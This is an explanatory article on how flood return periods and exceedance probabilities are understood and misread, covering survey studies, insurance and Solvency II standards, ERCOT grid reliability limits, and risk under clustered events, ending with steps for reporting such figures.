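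Knowing about probability seems to help people understand return periods more than knowing about floods does. *A Once-in-one-Hundred-Year Event?* (Lee, Torell and Newman, 2021) surveyed people's understanding of official American flood terms after Hurricane Harvey. People who understood independent probabilities were more likely to interpret the terms correctly, but education and recent experience of a severe flood made no significant difference. *Drawing a better understanding of flood quantiles from a bag* (2023) describes how French hydrologists teach return periods to the public, because they find that even students struggle with them. Visitors draw marbles from a bag of 100, one of which is red. If they put the marble back each time, every draw has a 1% chance of being red, whatever came before.

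The way a question is asked also affects the answers. In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, almost 15% of homeowners in areas at risk of flooding chose a probability of zero from a list of categories. When asked for a return period instead, 28% answered that a flood would never reach their home. Some of them may have meant only that they did not expect a flood in their lifetime.

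### The "flood is due" effect

Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested whether return periods change how people react to the date of the last flood. Their 2018 paper reports two experiments, which the American Meteorological Society describes in *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*. In the first, 243 college students each saw a picture of a hypothetical creek marked with several flood levels. Each student was randomly assigned to see the levels labelled with return periods, with percent chances per year, or only with the letters A, B and C.

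Some students in each group learned that a flood last year had reached the level their group knew as "10-year", "10%" or "A". The rest learned that the last such flood was ten years ago. All then marked the likelihood of another flood on a line without numbers, and the researchers converted the marks into probabilities.

Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if the last one came ten years ago than if it came one year ago, which Grounds and colleagues call the "flood is due" effect. Students who saw only letters showed the opposite pattern. The date of the last flood made the least difference to students who saw percentages.

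The picture, or the lack of water heights on it, might have influenced these results, so the researchers changed both in a second experiment with 803 people recruited online. The two opposite effects appeared again and were larger, but the group given percentages showed neither. That group still overestimated the risk, but by the least, and was not significantly less concerned for the people living by the creek.

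The design made the effect more likely to appear, because anyone who thinks floods follow a timetable will expect a 10-year flood now if the last one came exactly ten years ago. Most people don't know when their river last had a 100-year flood, so they are less likely to think the next one is due. The opposite mistake, feeling safe after a recent flood, is easier to make with long return periods. Polatel, an engineer with the US Army Corps of Engineers, wrote in August 2026 that people in Florida have repeatedly told her that after a 500-year storm "we are good for another 499 years".

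### When is it reasonable to expect another flood soon?

If years are independent, the chance of a 10-year flood next year is 10%, whether the last one came one year ago or ten. The feeling that a flood is overdue may come from a belief that the average has to be restored. After ten years without a flood, nine are expected in the next 90 years, so the expected total for the century falls from ten to nine. Over 1,000 years, it falls from 100 to 99. The long-run average recovers without any extra floods because the first ten years become a smaller share of the record.

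If floods cluster, people who feel safer after a flood are wrong, because another flood is then more likely. In the earlier two-state Markov chain, an exceedance is nine times as likely right after another one as after a quiet period. Polatel notes that floods in many river basins do cluster, with long quiet intervals in between. An event becomes due only if events come at fairly regular intervals, like orders from a customer who restocks every 20 months.

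The students who saw only letters may have reasoned correctly, even if the creek's floods were independent. Nobody had told them the probability, so the date of the last flood was useful evidence about it. Suppose a student thought the annual chance was equally likely to be 5% or 20%. A flood last year would raise the student's estimate for next year from 12.5% to 17%. A flood ten years ago followed by nine quiet years would lower it to about 12%. The students who saw return periods or percentages already had the probability, so the date should not have changed their answers unless they doubted the figure or expected clustering.

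People have reason to doubt stated return periods. After two very wet hurricanes struck North Carolina, its governor, Roy Cooper, said that when two 500-year floods come within two years, "it's pretty clear it's not a 500-year flood". A New Hampshire Public Radio broadcast (2023) rejected this reasoning, correctly noting that unlikely events sometimes happen, but two such floods are still evidence that the stated probability is too low. Suppose there was initially a 1% chance that the true annual probability at some place was 2% instead of 0.2%. Floods of that size there in two successive years are 100 times as likely if the probability is 2%, so they would raise that 1% chance to about 50%. The evidence is weaker if the floods struck different places, or if people noticed this place only because it had flooded twice.

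Hydrologists revise their estimates in the same direction. In Polatel's example, a gauge with 40 years of data records a supposed 500-year flood. Adding that flood to the record may lower its estimated return period to 200 or 300 years.

### Stating the risk over 30 years

People can easily dismiss a 1% annual chance, and many cannot work out what it implies over a longer period. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, found one group that severely underestimated cumulative flood risk and another that moderately overestimated it. The underestimators also made riskier choices. An obvious remedy is to tell people that the chance is 26% over 30 years. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people saw more danger in flooding when the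 risk information covered a longer period, such as 30 years.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether the longer period also changes decisions. In a typical experiment, participants played 15 rounds, each time choosing between paying 450 units of play money for flood insurance and taking a 1% chance of losing 45,000. About one participant in 100 received real money, up to $95, based on their choices. Some participants saw only the chance of a loss in one year, and others saw only the chance over 30 years. The table shows how many chose the certain payment in the first round.

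| Experiment | Participants | Told 1% for one year | Increase if told 26% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with no mention of floods | 1,076 | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 72.0% | 5.7 points |

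The effect did not fade over the 15 rounds. It was smallest among residents of flood-prone counties, perhaps because most of them bought insurance anyway. In that experiment, it also disappeared in the round after a flood.

These results show that the wording changes behaviour, but not that it improves understanding. The price of insurance equalled the average loss, so whether to buy it depended on a person's attitude to risk, and neither choice was a mistake. A further experiment with 1,081 people suggests that many of them did not respond closely to the numbers. Compared with the one-year figure, a 5-year horizon raised purchases by 14.1 points and a 200-year horizon raised them by 16.8 points. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, even though the chance of a flood is about 5% over five years and 87% over 200.

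Chaudhry and colleagues also showed both figures to some residents of flood-prone counties. Averaged over all rounds, these people bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the annual figure, and 2.2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. The evidence for these small differences is weak, because the calculation treats each person's 15 choices as if they came from different people. An analysis that allowed for repeated choices found no significant differences.

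Percentages also did not fully prevent people from reasoning about whether a flood was "due". In the flood insurance experiment with 2,076 people, a flood in round 4 reduced purchases in the next round by about six points among those who saw the 1% figure, and purchases gradually recovered. A flood in round 11 had almost no such effect. Outside the laboratory, some households drop their insurance after a large loss, according to Polatel. But on average, the share of American homeowners with flood insurance rises after their community floods and then declines over about nine years. This pattern looks more like fading memory than a belief that the next flood is far off.

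Other researchers have found less benefit from the longer period. Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*, tested cumulative probabilities and pictures of the risk on homeowners in an online experiment. Neither had a significant average effect on demand for insurance, and nor did the two combined. Cumulative probabilities generally raised demand among younger homeowners and lowered it among older ones. These opposite effects could explain why the average effect was not significant, but differences between subgroups should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

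Bell and Tobin, in *Efficient and Effective?*, interviewed residents of a flood-prone town in Texas about four descriptions of the same flood: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. The descriptions residents understood best were not the most persuasive, and the 26% wording caused particular problems. In a follow-up in two towns in New York State, the 26% wording did best on understanding and persuasion combined. PreventionWeb's *USA* reports that internal tests at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national flood insurance program, favoured a percent chance within a stated period. These findings don't establish that 30 years is the best period to state.

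### How the 100-year flood became an official term

The 100-year flood entered American law as an administrative boundary. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. The program needed a benchmark for flood risk, North Carolina Sea Grant explains, and adopted the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. In 1973, Congress made insurance compulsory for most mortgaged buildings inside the mapped 100-year floodplain. The term was not designed to help people prepare for floods, according to New Hampshire Public Radio.

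A floodplain boundary doesn't show how flood risk varies on either side of it. The annual chance of a flood is about 1% at the edge of the floodplain, but could be 10% for a house beside the river and 0.9% for one just outside the line. The official designation may also do little to change voluntary decisions. Chaudhry and colleagues told some participants that their imaginary house stood in a Special Flood Hazard Area, FEMA's name for the mapped zone, and found no detectable effect on purchases.

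*'One-in-100-years' flood talk disastrously misleading and should change, risk experts say* (Deacon) reports that Australian planners also use the 1-in-100-year flood to decide where developers can build housing. Officials sometimes use return periods loosely. Axios' *Understanding what a 100-year flood really means* (2025) reports that Trump administration officials called the July 2025 flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas a "100-", "500-" or "1,000-year flood". The annual probabilities of such floods range from 1% to 0.1%.

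### What the newer terms leave unclear

American agencies increasingly use annual exceedance probability (AEP) instead of return periods. The US Geological Survey says this helps people remember that one rare flood does not make another less likely. It also concedes that return periods are easier to compare, because a 100-year flood is obviously larger than a 25-year flood. The South Australian government's WaterConnect site describes AEP as the preferred term, although "average recurrence interval" is still more common. The site itself uses the word "chance" with its readers.

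Readers can also misread annual exceedance probability (AEP), because USGS writes it as a fraction. A "0.2 AEP flood" has a 20% chance of occurring each year and a return period of five years, but a reader who takes the figure as 0.2% will think it is a 500-year flood. Even readers who understand the annual figure may misjudge the risk over longer periods. In EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel warns that a 1% chance in one year does not mean a 1% chance in a century.

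Neither term specifies a place. A separate USGS fact sheet covers 193 gauges on rivers that drain into Puget Sound, in Washington State. Each has a 1% chance of a 100-year flood in any year, but the chance that at least one gauge records such a flood is 22%. It would be 86% if floods at the gauges were independent. The expected number of gauges with a 100-year flood is 1.93 a year in either case, so with the 22% chance, an average of about nine gauges record one in years when any do. A state emergency office needs the 22% figure, while a resident concerned with one river needs the 1%.

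The 30-year figure covers a useful period but assumes that years are independent. Without that assumption, the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Like AEP, the figure also does not show whether the probability is out of date. Polatel asks which 100 years the "100-year flood" refers to, and the same question applies to an annual chance estimated from old records.

Replacing the numbers with words creates other problems. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) explains that calling a flood "unlikely" or saying "the likelihood is low" leads people to think of reasons why it won't happen. In *Flash flood knowledge and uncertainty communication in warnings* (2026), 1,235 survey respondents in Australia interpreted "likely" and "possible" in rainfall warnings inconsistently.

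Officials can misjudge which terms people know. Quainoo, Merrill and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in Public and Emergency Managers Flood Communications and Perceptions*, asked 918 Americans to choose the correct definitions of seven flood terms, which did not include the 100-year flood. About 88% understood "flash flood", but only 26% understood "flood stage" and 22% "areal flood". The 64 emergency managers in a parallel survey misjudged the public's understanding of five of the terms, and overestimated it for the two least familiar.

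## When does a return period help contingency planning, and what should accompany it?

Planners can use return periods to compare levels, though not to predict when an event will happen. A wall built to the 200-year flood protects a town better than one built to the 100-year flood on the same river, even if floods cluster.

Return periods also let a government set one standard for very different rivers, such as the 100-year flood, which might be 200 cubic metres a second on one river and 5,000 on another. Floods above the standard should then be equally frequent on both rivers, though the damage may differ. Francés, Beneyto and Aranda (2026), in *Flood Frequency Analysis revisited under spatially and temporally Compound Flood Extremes*, call the analysis used to estimate such levels a fundamental tool for hydraulic design and the statistical basis of official flood hazard scenarios.

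A return period also helps with long-run budgets. If each month with demand above 1,200 units costs the distributor $50,000 in emergency shipments, 0.6 exceedances a year cost $30,000 on average, however the exceedances are grouped. The distributor cannot work out from this average how much cash to keep. With the one large contract that arrives in 5% of years, a contract year costs $600,000. A fund that receives $30,000 a year would hold only $90,000 if the contract arrived after three years.

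### How far above, and for how long

Two products can have the same 20-month level of 1,200 units and need very different emergency stocks. If demand for the first is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000, it exceeds 1,200 by an average of 51 units in the months when it exceeds that level. Demand for the second is steadier, but an occasional bulk order takes it 400 units over the level. Each product has an average of 0.6 exceedances a year, so the average annual shortage is about 30 units for the first and 240 for the second.

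Duration matters in the same way. In a record of annual maxima, a river spilling over a wall for an hour and a river staying above it for three weeks each count as one flood, but the second may keep people out of their homes for months.

### A reserve that takes four periods to refill

Repeat exceedances during recovery are harder to plan for, because their probability depends on how exceedances cluster. Suppose an exceedance empties a reserve, such as emergency stock or a cash fund, that takes four periods to refill. Another exceedance before then uses up whatever has accumulated, and refilling starts again.

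In the earlier two-state Markov chain, the probability of an exceedance is 10% overall, 50% right after another exceedance and 1/18 after a quiet period. Its return period is 10, the same as for independent periods with a 10% probability. The chance of another exceedance before the reserve is full is

independent periods: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Markov chain: 1 − 0.5 × (17/18)³ = 58%

Refilling the reserve faster helps much less when exceedances cluster. Cutting the refill time from four periods to two lowers the risk from 34% to 19% under independence, but only from 58% to 53% in the chain, where half of all exceedances are followed by another in the next period. Keeping more than one full reserve works better. The table shows the chance that, in the four periods after an exceedance empties the first reserve, another exceedance occurs when no full reserve is left.

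| Full reserves at the start | Independent periods | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 58% |
| 2 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 15% |

A planner who assumed independence would probably stop at two reserves, and would then run out six times as often as expected.

In the chain, a single reserve is full in 76% of periods but at only 42% of exceedances, compared with 66% for both under independence. It is full more often overall because clustering leaves longer quiet spells, so inspecting it at random times would not reveal that it is less often full when needed.

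### Two curves for an insurer

Insurers account for repeat events by calculating two sets of return periods. An occurrence exceedance curve gives the probability that the largest single loss in a year will exceed a given amount. An aggregate exceedance curve gives the same probability for the year's total loss. Insurers abbreviate aggregate exceedance probability as AEP, which hydrologists use for annual exceedance probability, so a reader who works with both fields needs to check which is meant.

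Suppose one region has a storm that costs an insurer $100 million in 10% of years, and never more than one a year. Another region has three such storms in one year out of 30 and none in the other years. In both regions, the average loss is $10 million a year, and the single-storm loss expected to be exceeded no more than once in 200 years is $100 million. But the 1-in-200 level for the year's total loss is $100 million in the first region and $300 million in the second. An insurer with $150 million of capital could pay every claim in the first region but would fail the first time three storms hit the second region in a year.

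The two curves also correspond to different kinds of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. One kind pays when the loss from a single event passes an agreed amount, and another pays when the year's total loss does. Slow shifts in the weather can bring several windstorms in one winter, so an insurer that looks only at the first curve may buy too little of the second kind.

### The 1-in-200 standard

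Solvency II, the European Union's 2009 directive on insurance regulation, requires insurers to hold enough capital to absorb the coming year's losses with 99.5% probability. People often describe this as the ability to survive a 1-in-200-year event. The requirement covers losses from investments and claims together, so it resembles an aggregate curve more than a curve for single events.

The capital requirement is a quantile that insurers recalculate regularly, so its amount changes. For a supervisor, the 0.5% annual probability is easiest to interpret across many firms. If 2,000 insurers each held exactly the required capital and had calculated it correctly, an average of ten a year would lose more than they held. These insurers own similar investments and cover some of the same storms, so the supervisor should expect many years with no failures and a few with dozens.

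The 99.5% level does not limit the size of losses in the remaining 0.5% of cases. Switzerland's solvency test instead uses the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, much as bank regulators now use expected shortfall. The one-year probability also does not cover recovery. Under Solvency II, an insurer whose capital falls below the requirement normally has six months to restore it. This is like the refilling period in the reserve example, and the chance of a second large loss during it could be much higher than one would infer from the 0.5% annual probability.

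### One day in ten years

Electricity planners have long accepted a supply shortage on "one day in ten years". Most planners count days or events with any shortage, so the limit is 0.1 a year, but the phrase could also mean 24 hours of shortage per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, the second reading allows eight shortages in ten years.

Either way, the standard doesn't measure the size of a shortage. In February 2021, a winter storm led the Texas grid operator to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted almost three days. This counts as one event, as does a brief shortage on a summer evening.

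Texas has since added limits on duration and size. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* sets three criteria for the grid that ERCOT operates:

- Supply shortages that force power cuts must average no more than 0.1 a year.
- Each must last less than 12 hours.
- Each must be smaller than the amount of demand that ERCOT can safely rotate, which means taking turns so that no group of customers stays without power for too long.

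ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that several criteria help identify policies for both extreme and frequent events. It describes the second and third limits as maximums across all simulated outcomes, but the rule allows up to 1% of simulations to exceed each limit. If each simulation covers one year, this gives a 100-year return period for power cuts of 12 hours or more. A grid that just met the frequency limit could then have one such cut in every ten events.

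For the 2026 simulation, ERCOT (2026) proposed a size limit of 13,988 megawatts, based on information from transmission line operators. The cuts of February 2021 would have exceeded both new limits.

The three limits still don't restrict how close together events can be. Suppose a grid has five separate ten-hour power cuts in one week once every 50 years, on average, and none otherwise. The average is 0.1 events a year and no cut reaches 12 hours, so the grid meets the first two limits, and also the third if each cut is small enough. For a hospital that needs a week to replace its generator fuel, this would be much worse than five cuts spread over 50 years.

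### What more averages can add

The Public Utility Commission of Texas also requires ERCOT to report expected unserved energy, the average amount of electricity that customers want but do not get. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which assesses the continent's grids, uses this measure in its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, along with the traditional one-day-in-ten standard and the average number of hours of shortage a year. NERC rates an area as high risk if planned supplies would miss the area's official target or NERC's own baseline. It rates an area as elevated risk if the values are lower but still noticeable, with shortages likely mainly in extreme weather.

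Olson of NERC, quoted in Power Magazine, described the high-risk criteria as broadly in line with a one-day-in-ten-years threshold. Thirteen of the 23 areas assessed were at elevated or high risk within five years.

Planners can combine these averages. If a grid has 0.1 events, 0.3 hours of shortage and 300 megawatt-hours of unserved energy a year, the average event lasts 0.3/0.1, or 3 hours, and the average shortage during an event is 300/0.3, or 1,000 megawatts. But the same averages could come from nine events of one hour and one of 21 hours. All three measures are expected values, so they don't depend on whether events are clustered or spread out.

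The results also depend on forecasts of demand and supply. Ten of the groups that commented on ERCOT's assumptions for the Texas simulation of 2029 wanted more new power plants included, which would make the standard easier to meet. Demand is also uncertain, particularly because of new data centres. In its monthly report for June, ERCOT (2026) said that the adjusted demand forecast would not be ready until mid-August, which would delay the reliability assessment. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported that a pause on connecting new data centres could also affect the assessment. An event that ERCOT now expects once in ten years may have quite a different estimated frequency after the next forecast.

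### Should horizon risk replace the return period?

Serinaldi (2015) argues in *Dismissing return periods!* that engineers should use the exceedance probability and the risk of failure over a structure's design life instead of return periods. Serinaldi argues that people often misuse return periods even in the simplest setting, and that extending them to changing conditions or several variables creates further mistakes.

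A return period can be ambiguous when several variables are involved. Suppose waves and storm surge each have a 1% chance a year of exceeding their own "100-year" level, independently of each other. Both do so in the same year once in 10,000 years on average, while at least one does so about once in 50 years. A "100-year storm" could refer to either event, or to some third combination. A probability can also describe the wrong event, but the person stating it is more likely to say what has to happen.

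Volpi and colleagues agree that the probability of failure is the more appropriate measure when data are strongly correlated, but they worry that it is harder to understand than the return period, which engineers already use routinely. As a compromise, they propose the equivalent return period, which is the time over which the dependent sequence has the same probability of failure as an independent sequence has over one ordinary return period.

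In the Markov chain, the ordinary return period is 10. Independent periods have a risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over that time. Let L be the number of periods in which the chain reaches the same risk. Counting from an exceedance, the first period is quiet with a probability of 0.5 and each later one stays quiet with a probability of 17/18, so

0.5 × (17/18)^(L−1) = 0.9¹⁰

L = 1 + ln(0.9¹⁰/0.5) / ln(17/18) = 7.3 periods

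From an arbitrary start, the first period is quiet with a probability of 0.9. Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives L = 17.6 periods.

The same level is therefore a "7-period event" for someone rebuilding after an exceedance and an "18-period event" for someone whose plan starts at an unrelated time. Volpi and colleagues let the user choose the starting point, but they count from an exceedance in their formula and graph. Their finding that the equivalent return period is always shorter than the ordinary one applies only to that case. An engineer who used the 7.3 from their graph for a plan with an arbitrary start would shorten the ordinary return period when it should be lengthened.

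In their normally distributed examples, the two kinds of return period converge at very high levels. They would not converge if, even at those levels, half of all exceedances were immediately followed by another. For very rare events, the equivalent return period would then stay at about 0.6 times the ordinary one when counted from an exceedance, and at twice the ordinary one when counted from an arbitrary start.

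Engineers can also use the method to choose a level. Suppose a structure's owner wants an equivalent return period of 10 periods, counting from an exceedance, and that at any level under consideration, half of exceedances are followed by another in the next period. The level then needs an ordinary return period of about 14 periods.

### One equivalent figure for every horizon

An equivalent return period matches the true risk at only one horizon, even when its starting point is stated. The table compares the chain's actual risk with the risk a planner would calculate by putting 7.3 or 17.6 into the standard formula for independent periods.

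| Horizon | From an exceedance: actual | Using 7.3 | From an arbitrary start: actual | Using 17.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 50% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| 4 periods | 58% | 44% | 24% | 21% |
| 10 periods | 70% | 77% | 46% | 44% |
| 20 periods | 83% | 95% | 70% | 69% |

The approximation is reasonably accurate when counting starts at an arbitrary period. It is poor when counting starts at an exceedance, because half the sequences then have another exceedance in the next period, a higher share than in any independent sequence with a similar return period. For the reserve that takes four periods to refill, the approximation gives a risk of 44% instead of 58%.

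Converting to a return period is hard to defend when it requires a full model of dependence and then discards most of the information in that model. Anyone who can calculate the 7.3 can also calculate the 58%, which is what the plan needs. It is also doubtful that return periods are easier to understand outside engineering, since few residents of Stockton could define a 100-year flood. Serinaldi's argument is stronger for any plan with a definite horizon.

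However, horizon risk does not measure how many exceedances follow the first. Clustering lowers the chain's ten-period risk from an arbitrary start but doubles the chance of three or more exceedances, so a planner choosing between two sites should compare both probabilities.

### Simulated joint paths

Twelve monthly forecast quantiles are not enough to determine the probability of three exceedances in a year, or even the stock needed for the whole year. Adding twelve 95th percentiles of 1,200 units gives 14,400, which is the 95th percentile of the annual total only if all the months rise and fall together perfectly. If monthly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000, the same monthly forecasts give an annual 95th percentile of 12,693 for independent months and 13,559 for an AR(1) process with a month-to-month correlation of 0.75, starting from an arbitrary month.

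A forecaster can answer such questions by simulating joint paths. Each path is a possible sequence of values over the whole planning horizon and reflects the dependence between periods. The distributor might simulate next year's demand 10,000 times, apply its ordering and delivery rules to each path month by month, and calculate the share of paths in which it runs out of stock. The same paths give the distribution of the longest shortage and the chance of a second exceedance before the reserve is full. If the paths start from present conditions, all these results are conditional on those conditions.

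The paths can come from a fitted model, such as the Markov chain or an AR(1) process, or from sequences in past records. A third method, the Schaake shuffle from hydrology, joins existing monthly forecasts into paths. Suppose the forecast gives three equally likely values for January (900, 1,000 and 1,150) and three for February (950, 1,050 and 1,250). The forecaster takes three past years and ranks them by demand in each month. If the year with the highest January also had the highest February, one path combines 1,150 with 1,250, and the other two years' ranks determine the remaining pairs. The paths keep each month's forecast distribution and take the dependence between months from the past years.

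Hydrologists also simulate the weather and calculate the floods from it. In the EGU General Assembly's *Hydroclimate extremes across space and time* (2026), Vorogushyn and colleagues describe how they generate artificial weather for Germany under present and future climates and feed it into a continuous simulation of rivers to estimate flood levels. They check the method on the Ahr, where an extreme flood struck in July 2021, against estimates that draw on historical floods. A continuous simulation can calculate how wet the ground still is from the last storm when the next one arrives, whereas a separate calculation for each storm would have to assume it.

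Checking Texas's 12-hour limit requires simulation for a similar reason. Even accurate probabilities of a shortage in each hour of the year don't determine how often a shortage lasts twelve hours in a row.

Errors in the model of dependence carry over into the simulated paths, and a precise-looking result can hide them. Simulated paths also have sampling error. If the true share of years with a long power cut is 1%, the share in a run of 1,000 simulated years will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%, so a grid close to the limit could pass or fail by chance. More simulations reduce that error, but if they all reuse the same 40 historical years of weather, they will never include a winter worse than the worst of those 40.

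### Choosing what to report

A planner who has to turn a forecast quantile into a few usable figures can work through these steps:

1. Say what counts as an event and over what period, for example "a month with orders above 1,200 units". Give the exceedance probability for that period, and say whether the level is fixed or changes with each forecast.
2. For a ranking of levels or a long-run budget, add the expected number of events a year. The return period can go here too, described as a long-run average.
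3. For a plan with an end date, give the horizon risk, and say whether it starts from today's conditions, from an arbitrary time or from just after an event. Without a model of dependence, give the range from p to np.
4. If recovery takes time, give the chance of another event before it is complete, counting from an event.
5. If the cost depends on size, duration or the total over several periods, give those directly. This will usually require simulated paths.
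6. Say how many years of data the probability comes from and how far off it could be. If conditions are changing, give the dates to which it applies.

Few plans need every step. Suppose the distributor has a fixed level of 1,200 units, needs two months to replace its emergency stock, and knows that 30% of exceedances are followed by another the next month. Its managers might write: "In any month, orders have a 5% chance of exceeding 1,200 units, and the average excess is about 50 units. We expect 0.6 such months a year. Without using recent orders, we estimate a 37% chance of at least one such month next year. After one occurs, there is a 33% chance of another before we replace the emergency stock." The managers should state that the last two figures assume a Markov chain.
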